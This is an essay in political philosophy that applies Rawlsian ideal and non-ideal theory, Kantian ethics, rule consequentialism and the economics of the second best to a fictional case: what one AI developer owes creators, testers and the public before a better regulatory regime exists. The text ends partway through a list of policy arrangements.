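# Ideal Regimes and Present Duties: What a Developer Owes Before the Right Institutions Exist

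## The question, and the theory it draws on

Political philosophers distinguish the rules a society ought to have from what its members ought to do while those rules are missing. An ideal regime is the set of institutions and rules that would best govern an activity if they existed and people generally obeyed them. Existing law consists of the legal rules that bind an actor today, whether good or bad. The two often differ, and someone who sees the difference has to decide which, if either, to act on. A rich citizen may think a just tax code would take twice as much from her. A company may build a technology for which legislatures have written few rules and believe it knows roughly what better rules would be.

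Most of the philosophical work on such cases is called ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory is the study of what justice requires under favourable assumptions, above all that everyone complies. Non-ideal theory is about what people must do when some do not comply or when conditions are unfavourable. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999) drew the distinction in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He drew it for whole societies, so applying it to a single company takes some care.

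### Five developers and three rules

The example is fictional. Five developers compete with one another. A developer is an organisation that builds a technology and decides how to make and release it; these five are companies that train advanced AI models. The ideal regime for their industry would hold all five to three rules:

- Under the payment rule, each developer pays 2% of its revenue to the creators whose work trained its models.
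- Under the testing rule, an independent body tests every new model before release and can block the release.
- Under the waiting rule, all five developers wait six months before training a larger model.

No such regime exists. Existing law requires each developer only to publish a safety plan and report incidents. If it does both, a company can legally pay creators nothing, release a model that no outsider has tested, and immediately start training a larger one.

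One of the five developers accepts that the three rules are right. In practice a company would have good reason to distrust its own opinion about this, but the example sets that doubt aside to isolate a different question. What must the developer do now, if it knows what the best rules would be but also knows that nobody has enacted them and that its four rivals do not follow them?

One company acting alone can follow some of the three rules more fully than others. With revenue of $10 billion, the developer could set aside $200 million a year for creators, but it would have to find them and divide the money itself, which an agency would do under the ideal regime. The testing rule is harder to follow alone because no body has the power to block a release. The nearest substitute is to hire outside testers and promise to accept their verdict. Under the waiting rule, one developer can stop training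 for six months, but it cannot wait together with four others that are still training. All three would be cases of unilateral compliance, in which one actor follows a rule of the ideal regime while the others are not bound by it and do not follow it.

### Rawls on strict and partial compliance

Rawls wrote about the justice of what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. He mostly asked which principles would regulate a well-ordered society, where everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. He called this strict compliance theory, though later writers usually say "full compliance." Partial compliance theory studies how to deal with injustice, and he included in it the theory of punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution, compensation, and the weighing of one institutional injustice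 against another.

His ideal theory also assumes favourable circumstances, in which people can eventually achieve a just society. Non-ideal theory therefore has two branches, one for adjusting to natural limits and historical accidents and one for meeting injustice. A missing regulator could belong to either. If legislatures have neglected a duty to create one, its absence is an injustice. If the technology is so new that no legislature could have acted in time, the absence looks more like a historical accident, and the developer is coping with bad luck rather than responding to an injustice.

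Rawls granted that the problems of partial compliance are the pressing ones, "the things that we are faced with in everyday life". But he began with the perfectly just society because he believed that only ideal theory provides a basis for understanding those problems systematically. For instance, he thought that a discussion of when citizens may break the law in protest depends on a prior account of a just society.

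One of Rawls's cases shows how he thought the two parts connect. The rule of law ordinarily forbids punishing people for what they could not avoid. But suppose rival religious sects are collecting weapons for a civil war, and the government makes it an offence to have firearms in one's house. The offence applies whatever the householder knew or intended, unless they can show that someone else put the firearms there. Rawls thought that citizens might accept this statute, if the penalties were not too severe, because they would lose less liberty under it than the armed sects threaten to take. Liberty is still the governing value when war is near, but the rule that best protects it changes. A developer could similarly ask whether a lone six-month pause serves the purpose behind the waiting rule.

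Rawls derived the principles of a just society from a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose the principles without knowing what place they will have in that society. They choose assuming that everyone will generally comply, without cases of injustice in mind. Rawls therefore did not claim that the principles carry over intact to such cases, and wrote that "it is possible that they no longer hold" there. His guidance for these cases is brief. He held that people have a natural duty to remove injustices as far as circumstances permit, beginning with the most grievous, and he called this idea extremely rough.

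Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out in *Partial Compliance Theory* that Rawls asked under what conditions people could sustain full compliance, given what we know of their capacities. Part of his answer is coercion, though readers sometimes take full compliance to mean a society of saints who need no police. Citizens who share a sense of justice may still suspect that others are not doing their part, and the suspicion tempts them to stop doing theirs. Rawls therefore found it hard to imagine a successful voluntary income tax, even under nearly ideal conditions. Public penalties remove the grounds for suspicion, and in a well-ordered society the state may never need to impose them.

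The payment rule has the same structure as the tax. Under the regime, a developer pays its 2% with good reason to believe that four rivals are paying theirs. A developer that pays today has no such assurance, and paying puts it at a disadvantage that it would not create under the regime. Paying the same sum today is therefore not quite the same act, and anyone who argues from "the ideal regime would make us pay" to "we should pay now" has to explain why the difference does not matter.

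Rawls warned that principles suited to the basic structure may not work for the rules and practices of private associations. A company is much closer to a private association than to a constitution, so this is a further obstacle to deriving its duties from a theory of this kind. Ideal theory may still help the developer in a more modest way. Kugelberg and Stemplowska suggest that knowing what everyone would owe under full compliance can help to eliminate self-serving biases. A developer that asks only what it should pay while no rival pays anything may easily conclude that it owes nothing. If it starts from the figure of 2%, it at least has to explain why it should pay less.

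### Three things that "ideal" can mean

Defenders and critics of ideal theory have often misunderstood each other because they use "ideal" to mean different things. In *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, the political theorist Laura Valentini (2012) distinguished three contrasts in the debate: full versus partial compliance, utopian versus realistic theory, and end state versus transition.

The contrast between full and partial compliance raises the question of what people ought to do when others do not do their part. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that theorists can bring in noncompliance at two points. They can ask what those who intend to comply should do, given that others will not, or how to frame requirements for people who are all likely to fall short. The developer faces the first question, because it is willing to comply and its rivals are not. Legislators drafting the payment rule would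 face the second, and might prefer a flat percentage of revenue because it is hard to evade.

The fit is imperfect, though, because the four rivals break no law when they pay creators nothing, so it is unclear that they are failing to comply with anything. Kugelberg and Stemplowska observe that "noncompliance" may refer only to wrongful conduct, or to any conduct, however innocent, that falls short of a standard. Saying that the rivals act wrongly by not paying assumes that the ideal rules already give companies duties before anyone enacts them, which is the point in dispute. In the broader sense, the rivals fail to comply with the ideal rules whether or not they wrong anybody, so the developer can ask what their conduct means for its own duties without first deciding whether they act wrongly.

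Utopian and realistic theorists disagree about how far the facts of human life should limit principles of justice. Valentini places the philosopher G. A. Cohen at the utopian end, since he holds that principles of justice do not depend on facts at all. Rawls built in some facts, such as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Political realists would take many more into account, including greed, corruption and existing structures of power, and many of them would put peace and order ahead of justice.

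Valentini illustrates the trade-off with a duty to give to the poor. Suppose ideal justice requires the wealthy to give 60% of their income. A theorist who treats selfishness as fixed may recommend 1%, which people might actually give, but the low figure hides how far they fall short of what justice requires. Following the political theorist Joseph Carens, she concludes that the right amount of realism depends on the purpose of the theory. A measure of how badly a society is failing should not assume that people will act unjustly, while a prescription meant to work soon has to allow for common human flaws.

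The developer has already accepted the three rules when the example begins, so this dispute is mostly settled for it. The dispute arises again when the developer moves from judging regimes to deciding how to act. Valentini remarks that a theory of what a soldier should do on the battlefield must account for what soldiers can know and bear under fire. Similarly, a theory of what a company should do must account for investors, competitors and the absence of any body that could block a release.

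The remaining contrast is between the end state and the transition to it. In *The Law of Peoples*, a later book that Valentini quotes, Rawls described non-ideal theory as the study of how the long-term goal "might be achieved, or worked toward, usually in gradual steps". On that view, one needs to know the goal before one can judge the steps. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagreed, arguing that people can recognise an improvement, such as an end to racial discrimination, without a picture of the perfectly just society. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that a small improvement may take us further from a greater one. Valentini thinks that both have a point, and that philosophers have hardly begun to work out how the long-term goal should guide the choice of steps.

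The developer's question belongs here as well as under partial compliance, because what the developer does today may hasten or delay the regime. Legislators could take a voluntary payment scheme as evidence that the payment rule is workable, or as a reason to think the industry needs no law. Even a company that had settled how to behave towards four unwilling rivals would still have to ask how its behaviour affects the chances of the rules being enacted.

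### Four questions that are easy to run together

Rawls noted that we apply the words "just" and "unjust" to laws, institutions and whole social systems, and also to particular actions and persons. We can move from a verdict on one of these to a verdict on another without giving an argument for the step. The developer's case raises four questions that are worth keeping separate.

To find the best regime, one compares possible sets of rules and institutions on the assumption that people generally obey them. In the example, the best regime is the three rules, but this does not yet settle how anyone should act. Cohen went further than most on this point. On Valentini's account, he held that even complete knowledge of justice would not settle what to do, because justice is only one value among several, and people have to weigh it against the others in light of what is feasible. One need not share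 his view of justice to accept that knowing the best rules for all five developers does not settle the best act for one.

The law consists of the statutes and rulings in force, good or bad. They require the developer to publish a safety plan and report incidents. Rawls counted "no offence without a law" among the precepts of the rule of law, and he held that penalties should fall only on people who are able to know the law and have a fair opportunity to take it into account. A court therefore could not fairly fine the developer for ignoring a payment rule that nobody has enacted. But the developer may still have acted wrongly, so saying "we broke no law" does not answer a moral complaint.

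What this one actor ought to do now depends on its options, what its rivals are doing and the likely effects of each course. The description of the best regime contains none of this. We also cannot infer from a bad situation that someone acted wrongly. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. Sandy, a single mother, has to move out when a new owner buys her building. She finds a flat far from her work, buys a car for the commute, and then cannot afford the three-month deposit that landlords typically ask for. She may end up homeless although everyone directly involved has acted permissibly. The fault may lie elsewhere, for instance with a local government that neglected housing or public transport. Creators who receive nothing for their work could be in a similar position. They may have a complaint against the legislature, each developer, or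 both, and the fact that they go unpaid does not show which.

Whether the actor may be blamed depends on what it knew and could have done, so it is a separate question from whether the act was right. Kugelberg and Stemplowska use the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between duties relative to the facts and duties relative to the evidence. Officials who imprison an innocent person after an impeccable trial act wrongly relative to the facts but rightly relative to the evidence. A developer that hires competent testers who miss a dangerous fault is in a similar position. If it skips testing and the model happens to be harmless, it was still reckless, and people may fairly criticise it. A developer whose rivals made a joint wait impossible may escape blame for not having waited jointly, but it may still have done less than it should have to bring such a wait about.

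### The possible answers

The question that concerns the developer most directly is what it ought to do now. At least six answers are open to it:

- It must keep all three ideal rules at once, as far as one company can, whatever its rivals do.
- It must obey existing law, and owes nothing further.
- It must obey existing law and also those ordinary moral duties, such as the duties not to harm and not to deceive, that hold with or without a regime.
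- It must keep the ideal rules that still do good when one company keeps them alone, and in place of the others do whatever works best in the circumstances.
- It must do its fair share of what the ideal rules would require of the five together, or more than that share, or less, depending on how the other four behave.
- It must help to bring the regime into being, which is a different task from acting as if the regime existed.

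Some of these exclude one another. A company cannot hold both that it owes nothing beyond the law and that it owes creators 2% of its revenue. Others can be combined, since a developer can pay creators and campaign for a payment law in the same year. If it cannot do everything at once, it needs a way to choose. It could consider how far each option is from the ideal, how urgent a need it would meet, or how satisfactory it would be if partly realised now.

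## The case for following the ideal rules now

The most demanding answer is that the developer must already keep all three ideal rules, whatever its rivals do. Anyone who gives this answer must explain how a rule can bind one actor when it is justified by what happens if everyone keeps it. Two traditions in moral philosophy offer an explanation. Immanuel Kant asked people to act as though they were already making law for a community of free and equal persons. Rule consequentialists judge acts by the set of rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. Both traditions have trouble dealing with people who do not follow the rules, so their defenders have revised them substantially.

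### Kant's lawmaking member

Kant, writing in the 1780s and 1790s, held that morality rests on a single principle that binds people whatever they want. He called it the categorical imperative and stated it in several ways. The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that one could not at the same time will everyone to act on. The Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He also asked each person to act as a lawmaking member of a kingdom of ends, a community in which all rational beings live under laws that they themselves make.

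Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, explains how Kant's kingdom of ends develops from his Formula of Humanity. By "humanity" Kant meant the capacity to choose one's ends by reason. We use people merely as means when we treat them in a way they cannot possibly assent to. Even if they would not mind, they must have the chance to accept or refuse, which requires knowing what is going on and having some power to stop it.

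Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, but does not intend to. If the lender believes him, she does not get to decide whether to give him the money, because she thinks she is lending it. If she sees through him and hands over the money anyway, she is giving him a handout or pretending to believe him, and has still not accepted the false promise. Deception and coercion rank as the most basic wrongs under this formula because they take away, respectively, the knowledge and the power people need to choose. By the same reasoning, an end is good only if everyone who contributes to it is in a position to choose it. In effect, each contributor gets a vote, as everyone does in the kingdom of ends.

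We do not live in such a world. Kant thought that the moral law still applies, "because it commands categorically". As Korsgaard reads him, we must always act as if we lived in a kingdom of ends, whatever other people do and however badly things turn out. Two of his other beliefs make this less reckless than it sounds. He thought that a person who deals honestly with others is responsible only for her own part in what follows. He also thought that we have moral grounds for faith in a God who has arranged nature so that right action helps bring the kingdom about, in ways we cannot see. Someone without that faith has less reason to expect that following the rules when others do not will turn out well.

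In the developer's case, Kant's test applies most directly to the creators. If the company trained its models on their work without asking, those creators contributed to a project they had no vote on. They have this complaint even before any legislature acts, and regardless of what the four rivals do.

### Korsgaard on dealing with evil

In a notorious essay, Kant imagined a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. Kant held that the householder may not lie even then, and that liars are responsible for whatever follows. If the victim has slipped out unnoticed, and the lie sends the murderer into the street where he finds and kills the victim, others may justly accuse the liar of causing the death.

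Korsgaard argues that Kant's formulas lead to different answers in this case. On her reading of the Formula of Universal Law, the test is whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same circumstances did it. False promises fail, because nobody would lend money on them if they were the usual way of raising cash. The lie to the murderer passes, because he supposes the householder does not know that he is a murderer, and so would believe the answer even if everyone always lied to murderers. The Formula of Humanity rules out all lies, including this one, since nobody can assent to being deceived.

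She keeps both formulas but puts them on two levels, a model she takes from Rawls. As she describes his theory, a society so poor that equal liberties would be an empty formality may accept some temporary inequality, if the inequality benefits those at the bottom and helps create conditions in which the liberties would be real. For individuals, the kingdom of ends is normally an ideal to live up to, but it becomes "a goal to seek" when living up to it would make someone a tool of evil. The Formula of Universal Law is the lower level, and no circumstances justify violating it.

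The ideal still guides people who have to depart from it. It helps them pick the least objectionable measure available, and it explains why a decent person regrets even a justified lie. Korsgaard points out that Kant himself thought about war this way. He believed that nations could realise the highest political good only in peace, but he did not ask them to be pacifists. He drew up laws of war with peace as their long-range goal.

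The exception is narrow. Korsgaard rejects the everyday idea that we may set a rule aside whenever keeping it would have very bad results, because it is then hard to explain why slightly bad results are not enough. A developer therefore cannot use her theory to escape the payment rule merely because it would lose customers by paying. Its rivals spend the money on something else, but they are not deceiving it or exploiting its honesty to do harm.

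The waiting rule fits the exception better, though not perfectly. Whether a competitive market counts as an evil circumstance is debatable, but Korsgaard also has in mind conditions that make an ideal impossible to realise, and a single company can only work towards a joint wait, not realise one alone. The floor still applies in the meantime. For example, the developer may not announce a pause and secretly keep training, because this deception works only while most companies that announce a pause mean it.

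In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, Alexander Pruss disputes the gap between the two levels, arguing that the Formula of Universal Law commits Kant to the wrongness of lying after all. If he is right, the minimum standard is as strict as the ideal, at least for lies, and Korsgaard's householder has no weaker rule to fall back on. The result of the universal law test also depends on how people describe their purposes. All five developers can train without pause in order to keep up with one another, but they cannot all do it in order to get ahead. A company's managers will be inclined to choose the description that passes the test.

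### The best code for nearly everyone

Consequentialists judge things by how good their results are. An act consequentialist calls an act wrong if some available alternative would have done more good. A rule consequentialist uses results only to choose the rules, and calls an act wrong if those rules forbid it. George Berkeley, arguably the first rule consequentialist, wrote in 1712 that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

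Brad Hooker has done most to defend this view in recent decades. In his version, which Hooker and Fletcher (2008) state in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if 90% of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

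Hooker considers what happens when people internalise a code, not just when they obey it, because acceptance has its own effects. It reassures people about how others will behave, but teaching the code places a burden on someone. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003, revised 2023), gives a numerical example. Suppose a simple code has an expected value of *n* once people accept it, and a more demanding code has *n* + 5. If teaching them reduces these values by 1 and 7 respectively, the simple code has the higher net value, *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2.

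Hooker uses these costs to explain why the best code would not make an exception whenever breaking a rule does more good. People would be tempted to believe that an exception applied to them, and nobody could rely on anyone else. A payment rule that excused any company whose rivals were not paying would have the same problem. In an industry where nobody pays, every company could claim the excuse, so none would start paying.

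In *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, Caleb Perl defends the idea, odd as it may seem, that a code could bind people who live where few accept it. He uses a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A sheriff in a small town does not know who committed a murder, and a mob will hang five people unless he frames one person for it. If he can get away with this, four more people will survive, but most of us think framing someone would be wrong.

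Perl traces the wrong of framing an innocent person to the great value of a justice system that people trust. An act consequentialist leaves this value out because one sheriff cannot create that trust and one secret act cannot destroy it. A rule consequentialist can count it because a society that generally accepted framing the innocent would lose that trust. If a benefit of cooperation can shape the sheriff's duty even though he cannot bring it about alone, perhaps the benefits of the ideal regime can shape the developer's. However, the sheriff holds office in an existing justice system that people rely on, while the developer would be acting for the sake of a system that does not exist yet.

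The three rules of the regime are also more specific than anything in Hooker's code. He ranks codes for the whole of humanity, and longer codes are harder to teach, so the best one would be short. It would contain rules against injuring people, stealing and breaking promises, and duties to do good for others and to prevent disasters, both limited by how much a person must sacrifice over a lifetime. It is unlikely to include a levy of 2% of revenue. To derive the regime from this code, the developer would have to show that each of the three rules applies a general rule to its industry. The payment rule might follow from the rule against stealing, if training on published work without permission takes something that belongs to its creators. The waiting rule would have to follow from the duty to prevent disasters, so the case for it would depend on whether one company's waiting would prevent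 any.

### Rules that are best only if everyone keeps them

In the simplest kind of rule consequentialism, the best rules are those that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Parfit used pacifism to show what is wrong with this view, in what he called the ideal world objection. If nobody ever used violence, the world would be peaceful, so "never use violence" is among the best possible rules by this standard. But some people are violent, and a pacifist cannot protect herself or anyone weaker from them.

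The problem remains if we amend the rule to "never use violence unless someone else uses it first, in which case defend yourself and others." In *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018), the philosopher Abelard Podgorski repeats Parfit's point that the condition never comes into play in a world where everyone follows the rule. The amended rule therefore scores the same as plain pacifism, and so does "never use violence unless someone else does, in which case kill as many people as possible." We therefore cannot use a world of full compliance to choose between these instructions for a world where not everyone complies.

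The waiting rule has the same gap. Suppose two versions of the rule both require all five developers to wait six months, but differ in what a developer should do if its rivals refuse. The first has it continue training with extra safeguards, while the second has it abandon its safeguards and train as fast as it can. If everyone waits, neither clause applies and the results are identical. The ideal regime therefore doesn't tell a developer what to do when its rivals refuse to wait.

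Hooker's figure of 90% addresses this problem. It leaves some people outside the code, so the code needs rules for dealing with them, including rules about punishment. He describes the number as a compromise, meant to be close enough to 100% to preserve the idea of a morality for everyone, but far enough below it to make partial compliance a serious matter. Hooker and Fletcher admit that these considerations do not require exactly 90%, but they think this matters little so long as the resulting rules are plausible.

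A single percentage also doesn't show who the remaining people are or what they do. Podgorski gives the example of a rule that the wealthiest 10% should donate half their income. The rule achieves a great deal if the 10% who reject it are the poorest, but nothing if they are the wealthiest. With five developers, the nearest available rates are 80% and 100%, and if four of them keep a waiting rule, the results will differ considerably depending on whether the fifth is the smallest company or the largest. The developer's actual situation is even further away, since only one company in five accepts the rule.

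Michael Ridge proposed a different repair in 2006, which he called variable-rate rule-utilitarianism. He would work out the expected value of a code at every rate of acceptance and take the average, rather than choose one rate. He worried that rules chosen for a world where 90% of people accept them would work badly where fewer do. For example, when nearly everyone accepts good rules, preaching morality to the rest seems arrogant, but it may be an unpleasant necessity when only 60% accept them. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the fixed-rate code can already handle this, because its general duty to do good for others requires preaching where it would do enough good without too great a sacrifice.

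They also show how an average can mislead. Suppose code A has a value of 100 whether 100%, 50% or 1% of people accept it. Code B has a value of 323 at full acceptance and −10 at the two lower rates. B's average is 101, so it beats A's 100, although it does harm unless everyone accepts it. The waiting rule has a similar structure. Under an averaging method, a large enough benefit from developers waiting together could oblige a single developer to wait alone, even if waiting alone does harm.

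Parfit preferred rules that do best at every rate of acceptance. In *Climb every mountain?*, Ridge (2009) claims that his own view keeps Parfit's main insight while avoiding a fatal objection to Parfit's view. Podgorski objects that there may be no rules that do best at every rate, because one code can be best when most people accept it and another when few do.

Rule consequentialists can also build exceptions into the code. Hooker's code includes a duty to prevent disaster, even when that means breaking other rules. He concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is unclear how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster, and the threshold presumably differs for telling a lie and for harming an innocent person. But this duty gives the developer a reason not to wait if it believes, on good evidence, that its absence would leave development to someone dangerously careless.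 A developer in a race will find this easy to believe, so it needs better evidence than its own suspicion.

The code also has a clause against free riding. Hooker and Fletcher qualify the rules so that nobody owes kindness or "self-denying restraint" to people who refuse to show the same in return. This clause cancels only what the developer owes its four rivals, who refuse to show restraint. It does not release the developer from the waiting rule, even though waiting is a form of restraint, because the wait mainly protects the public, who have refused nothing. It also does not excuse withholding payment from creators, who are not parties to the competition.

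### Podgorski's distant worlds

Podgorski thinks all these repairs rest on a wrong diagnosis. In his view, the trouble with the simple theory and its repaired versions is that they make one person's duties depend on worlds she cannot bring about by her own choices. Those who propose the repairs assume the trouble is the simple theory's unrealistically good world, so they substitute worlds with lower rates of acceptance. But a single person can no more bring about 90% acceptance than 100%.

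To show this, he invents science-fiction devices. When triggered, a goodmine releases an endless supply of good things, and a badmine destroys the universe. Suppose a goodmine goes off if 90% of people accept the rule "Do a jumping jack at noon every day", and a badmine goes off if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while fewer than 90% accept it. Hooker's test selects this rule, because no other rule would do nearly as much good at 90% acceptance. But hardly anyone accepts it now, so anyone who followed it would destroy the universe.

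The disaster clause doesn't solve the problem, because Podgorski can stipulate that the goodmine goes off only if people accept an unconditional rule. A code with an exception for disasters never sets it off and therefore ranks lower. Averaging across rates of acceptance also fails. If a goodmine goes off at every rate from 80% upwards, those benefits outweigh whatever happens at the actual low rate.

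One could instead give the results of the agent's own act in this world a veto. Podgorski considers this for theories that rank rules by the results of people's complying with them. Suppose the best code tells an agent to do something that falls short of the best available act. A second code could match the first everywhere except in her exact situation, where it tells her to do the best act. It does better here and equally well everywhere else, so it replaces the first. Repeating this for every situation makes rule consequentialism require just what act consequentialism requires. Without the veto, however, results in distant worlds can outweigh catastrophic results of the agent's act in this one.

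The example does not need magic. Suppose a foundation will fund an enormous programme of safety research if at least four of the five developers wait, but only one is willing to. If we rank rules by their results at 80% acceptance, the promised money counts heavily in favour of waiting. But the foundation will never pay it, and nothing the willing developer does can change that. Podgorski thinks an offer whose condition won't be met should make no difference to what anyone ought to do, and here it is hard to disagree.

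Podgorski's opponents might ignore the strange devices and rank rules only by their effects in normal worlds. He finds this arbitrary, since the effects of universal pacifism have the same pattern in a milder form. He is right that the pattern matters more than the devices, but it is more common in some cases than in others. Some benefits grow steadily with each person who follows a rule, and others appear only when enough people do. His objection is strongest where benefits are of the second kind, as is much of the value of a joint wait in an industry with five competitors.

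Perl instead proposes that we stop comparing imaginary worlds and credit rules with goods that actually exist. Rules that classify fair trials as right get credit for the real benefits of a stable justice system, and rules that recommend framing people do not. This may defend the sheriff's duty, but it gives less support to following a regime that nobody has set up, because such a regime has produced few goods to credit to its rules. The dispute remains unsettled, because Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, still discusses excessive idealisation as one of the main objections to the theory.

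The argument also applies to Kant's universal law test. In Korsgaard's version, we imagine that everyone acts on a maxim and ask whether it would still achieve its purpose. A suitably placed device could change that result too, without changing what the agent can do. According to Podgorski, the argument does not apply to Rawls, because Rawls used ideal worlds to judge institutions, and a judgment about institutions does not automatically apply to the acts of one company.

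### The three rules in one company's hands

Podgorski does allow for reasons that come from what a group does. He distinguishes patterns of behaviour that exist, or would exist if the agent acted in a certain way, from patterns that she cannot help bring about. Someone who drives the getaway car has a reason not to join in the robbery even if it will take place without him. Podgorski contrasts this with a case from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a patient needs two doctors, Slice and Patch, for an operation, and each goes golfing knowing that the other will not turn up. It is much less clear that Slice ought to have gone in, because starting an operation that nobody will finish is futile at best and may harm the patient.

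The payment rule resembles the robbery. If using creators' work without paying wrongs them, a developer that does so takes part in an existing wrong, and it is no defence that its rivals do the same. Most of the benefit of paying also does not depend on rivals paying. The developer's $200 million a year is a fifth of what the regime would raise from five companies of the same size, and a creator who receives $500 can spend it whether or not anyone else pays.

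Even so, the argument does not support a figure of exactly 2%. Legislators might choose a flat percentage because it is hard to evade, but that reason does not apply to a company that is willing to pay, and finding the recipients will use up some of the money. Nor does the argument settle the question of fair shares, which is whether it is too much to ask a company to pay its full share when its competitors pay nothing. But the Kantian and the rule consequentialist can both say that the developer owes creators something now, and Podgorski's objection does little to weaken that conclusion.

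Voluntary outside testing provides only part of what the ideal rule would. Testers can find a dangerous fault in a developer's model whether or not its rivals hire any, and this makes the people who would have used the model safer. But the developer chooses and pays the testers and can overrule them, so it gets the information the ideal rule would produce without the independent check.

The case for following the ideal rules now is weakest when those rules require waiting. The lone developer is in the position of Slice. If it stops for six months while four rivals go on training, larger models will probably arrive at about the same time as before, and the most cautious company may have less influence over them. This is an instance of the economic theory of the second best, which holds that when one condition of an ideal is missing, meeting the others can make things worse. One exception is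 a developer more than six months ahead of everyone else, which could delay the largest models by waiting alone, at least for a while. That delay would be its reason to wait, and it would not need to appeal to what the ideal regime requires of all five developers.

### A wrong that the rule reveals but cannot repair

The ideal rules can be useful to the developer even where it should not follow them. Korsgaard thinks it appropriate to regret a justified departure from an ideal, because nobody would have to do such a thing in better circumstances. Her point can be extended from acts to situations. An ideal rule often exists because somebody would have a complaint without it, and that person still has the complaint when the developer has good reason not to follow the rule unilaterally.

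The waiting rule protects people who bear the risks of a race between companies but have no say in its pace. When the developer keeps training because a lone pause would achieve nothing, those people are still exposed and still have no say. The decision may be correct, but it does not justify telling them that the pace is acceptable. The developer should be able to admit that the industry is imposing a risk on them that a better regime would not allow, and that its own models add to that risk.

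Paying creators now, as the ideal rules would require, does real good but has a similar problem. On Kant's view, the creators' complaint is partly that nobody gave them the chance to agree or refuse. If the developer sets aside $200 million, decides by itself who counts as a creator and sends out the money, they are better off than if it had paid nothing, but it has again settled the matter without them.

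## Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

Even if keeping three rules is best, it does not follow that keeping two is better than keeping one, or that keeping one is better than keeping none. Economists often made this inference about markets until Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that it is invalid. A developer may make the same inference if it rejects a duty to keep all the ideal rules but still thinks that it should keep as many as it can.

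### A monopoly that pollutes

Suppose the demand for a good is P = 100 − Q, so that at a price of $60 people buy 40 units. Each unit costs $20 to produce and causes $40 of pollution damage to other people, so its full cost to society is $60. The best output is 40 units, because any further unit would be worth less to its buyer than it costs society.

Competition and a $40 pollution charge together produce this output. Competition pushes the price down to what firms must pay to make a unit, and the charge makes them pay for the harm as well. The price is then $60, and people buy 40 units.

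Now suppose neither condition holds. A single firm controls the market and pays nothing for its pollution. To sell more, it has to cut the price on every unit, so each extra unit brings in only 100 − 2Q. It stops at 40 units, where the revenue from an extra unit equals the firm's own cost of $20, and charges $60. Buyers value the 40 units at $3,200 and society bears costs of $2,400, which leaves a net social benefit of $800, the same as in the ideal. The monopolist restricts output to raise its price, and this happens to offset the missing pollution charge.

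A reformer then breaks up the monopoly but cannot get the charge enacted. The price falls to $20 and sales rise to 80 units. Buyers value these units at $4,800, but they also cost society $4,800, so the whole gain is lost even though the market meets one more ideal condition than before. Introducing the charge while leaving the monopoly in place also makes things worse, though by less.

| Market | Pollution charge | Units sold | Net social benefit |
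|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | None | 40 | $800 |
| Competition | None | 80 | $0 |
| Monopoly | $40 | 20 | $600 |
| Competition | $40 | 40 | $800 |

The two faults here cancel exactly, which would happen only by luck. But repairing one of two faults can do harm even when they don't cancel exactly.

### The general theorem

Lipsey later recalled telling Lancaster that economists studying particular problems, such as tariffs, kept discovering the same theorem in different forms. A senior colleague told him to publish at once. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, links this haste to the many errors in the original paper, which a 1973 reprint corrected.

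Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, goes through the proof. We want to make some quantity F(x₁, …, xₙ) as large as possible, where each x might be the amount of a good. A constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes which combinations are possible. Write Fᵢ for the change in F from a small increase in xᵢ, and Gᵢ for the corresponding change in G. At the optimum, every good i satisfies

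Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ.

The left side is the rate at which we could exchange good i for good n without gaining or losing value. The right side is the rate at which we can turn one into the other. If the two rates differed, we could do better by producing more of one good and less of the other.

Suppose an obstacle keeps one pair out of balance, so that F₁/Fₙ = k · G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. If we maximise F again under this extra constraint, the condition for each remaining pair acquires a correction factor, which depends on the interaction between good i and the goods in the unbalanced pair. This factor usually differs from 1, so the old condition is usually no longer the right one to meet. Lipsey and Lancaster (1973), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, concluded that the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

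The effect can be large. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, calculates it for an economy with three goods, in which the ideal is to tax none of them. If one good carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, the best tax on a second good is about 4.6%, and abolishing a tax of up to 9.6% on it lowers welfare. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing a tax of up to 61% on the second good lowers welfare. This happens because the fixed tax leads people to buy too little of the first good compared with the others, and taxing the second good partly restores the balance between the first and second.

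The ideal rules for the five developers could interact in a similar way. Suppose a legislature enacts the waiting rule without the testing rule. During the six-month wait, the companies keep buying chips, so the first models they train afterwards may be a bigger jump than any before, and still nobody can block their release. This may or may not be worse than having no rules, and we can't tell which just from the fact that the waiting rule belongs to the best set.

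### What "closer to the ideal" measures

Competition without a pollution charge meets more of the ideal's conditions than the monopoly does, but the monopoly already produces the same net social benefit as the ideal, so which is closer depends on what we measure. "Distance from the ideal" can mean how many ideal rules are in force, how similar the institutions are to the ideal ones, how close they come to achieving the same justice, or how many steps are left and how difficult they are.

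Suppose the legislature that governs the five developers is considering four arrangements:

- **A bargain.** The payment and waiting rules become law, but to win the industry's support legislators forbid compulsory testing for ten years.
- **An advisory agency.** It has the departments, staff and procedures of the ideal regulator, but no powers, and the companies mostly ignore it.
- **Strict liability.** There is no regulator, but courts make developers pay for any harm their models cause and for any work they use without permission. To avoid lawsuits, the companies pay creators and test carefully.
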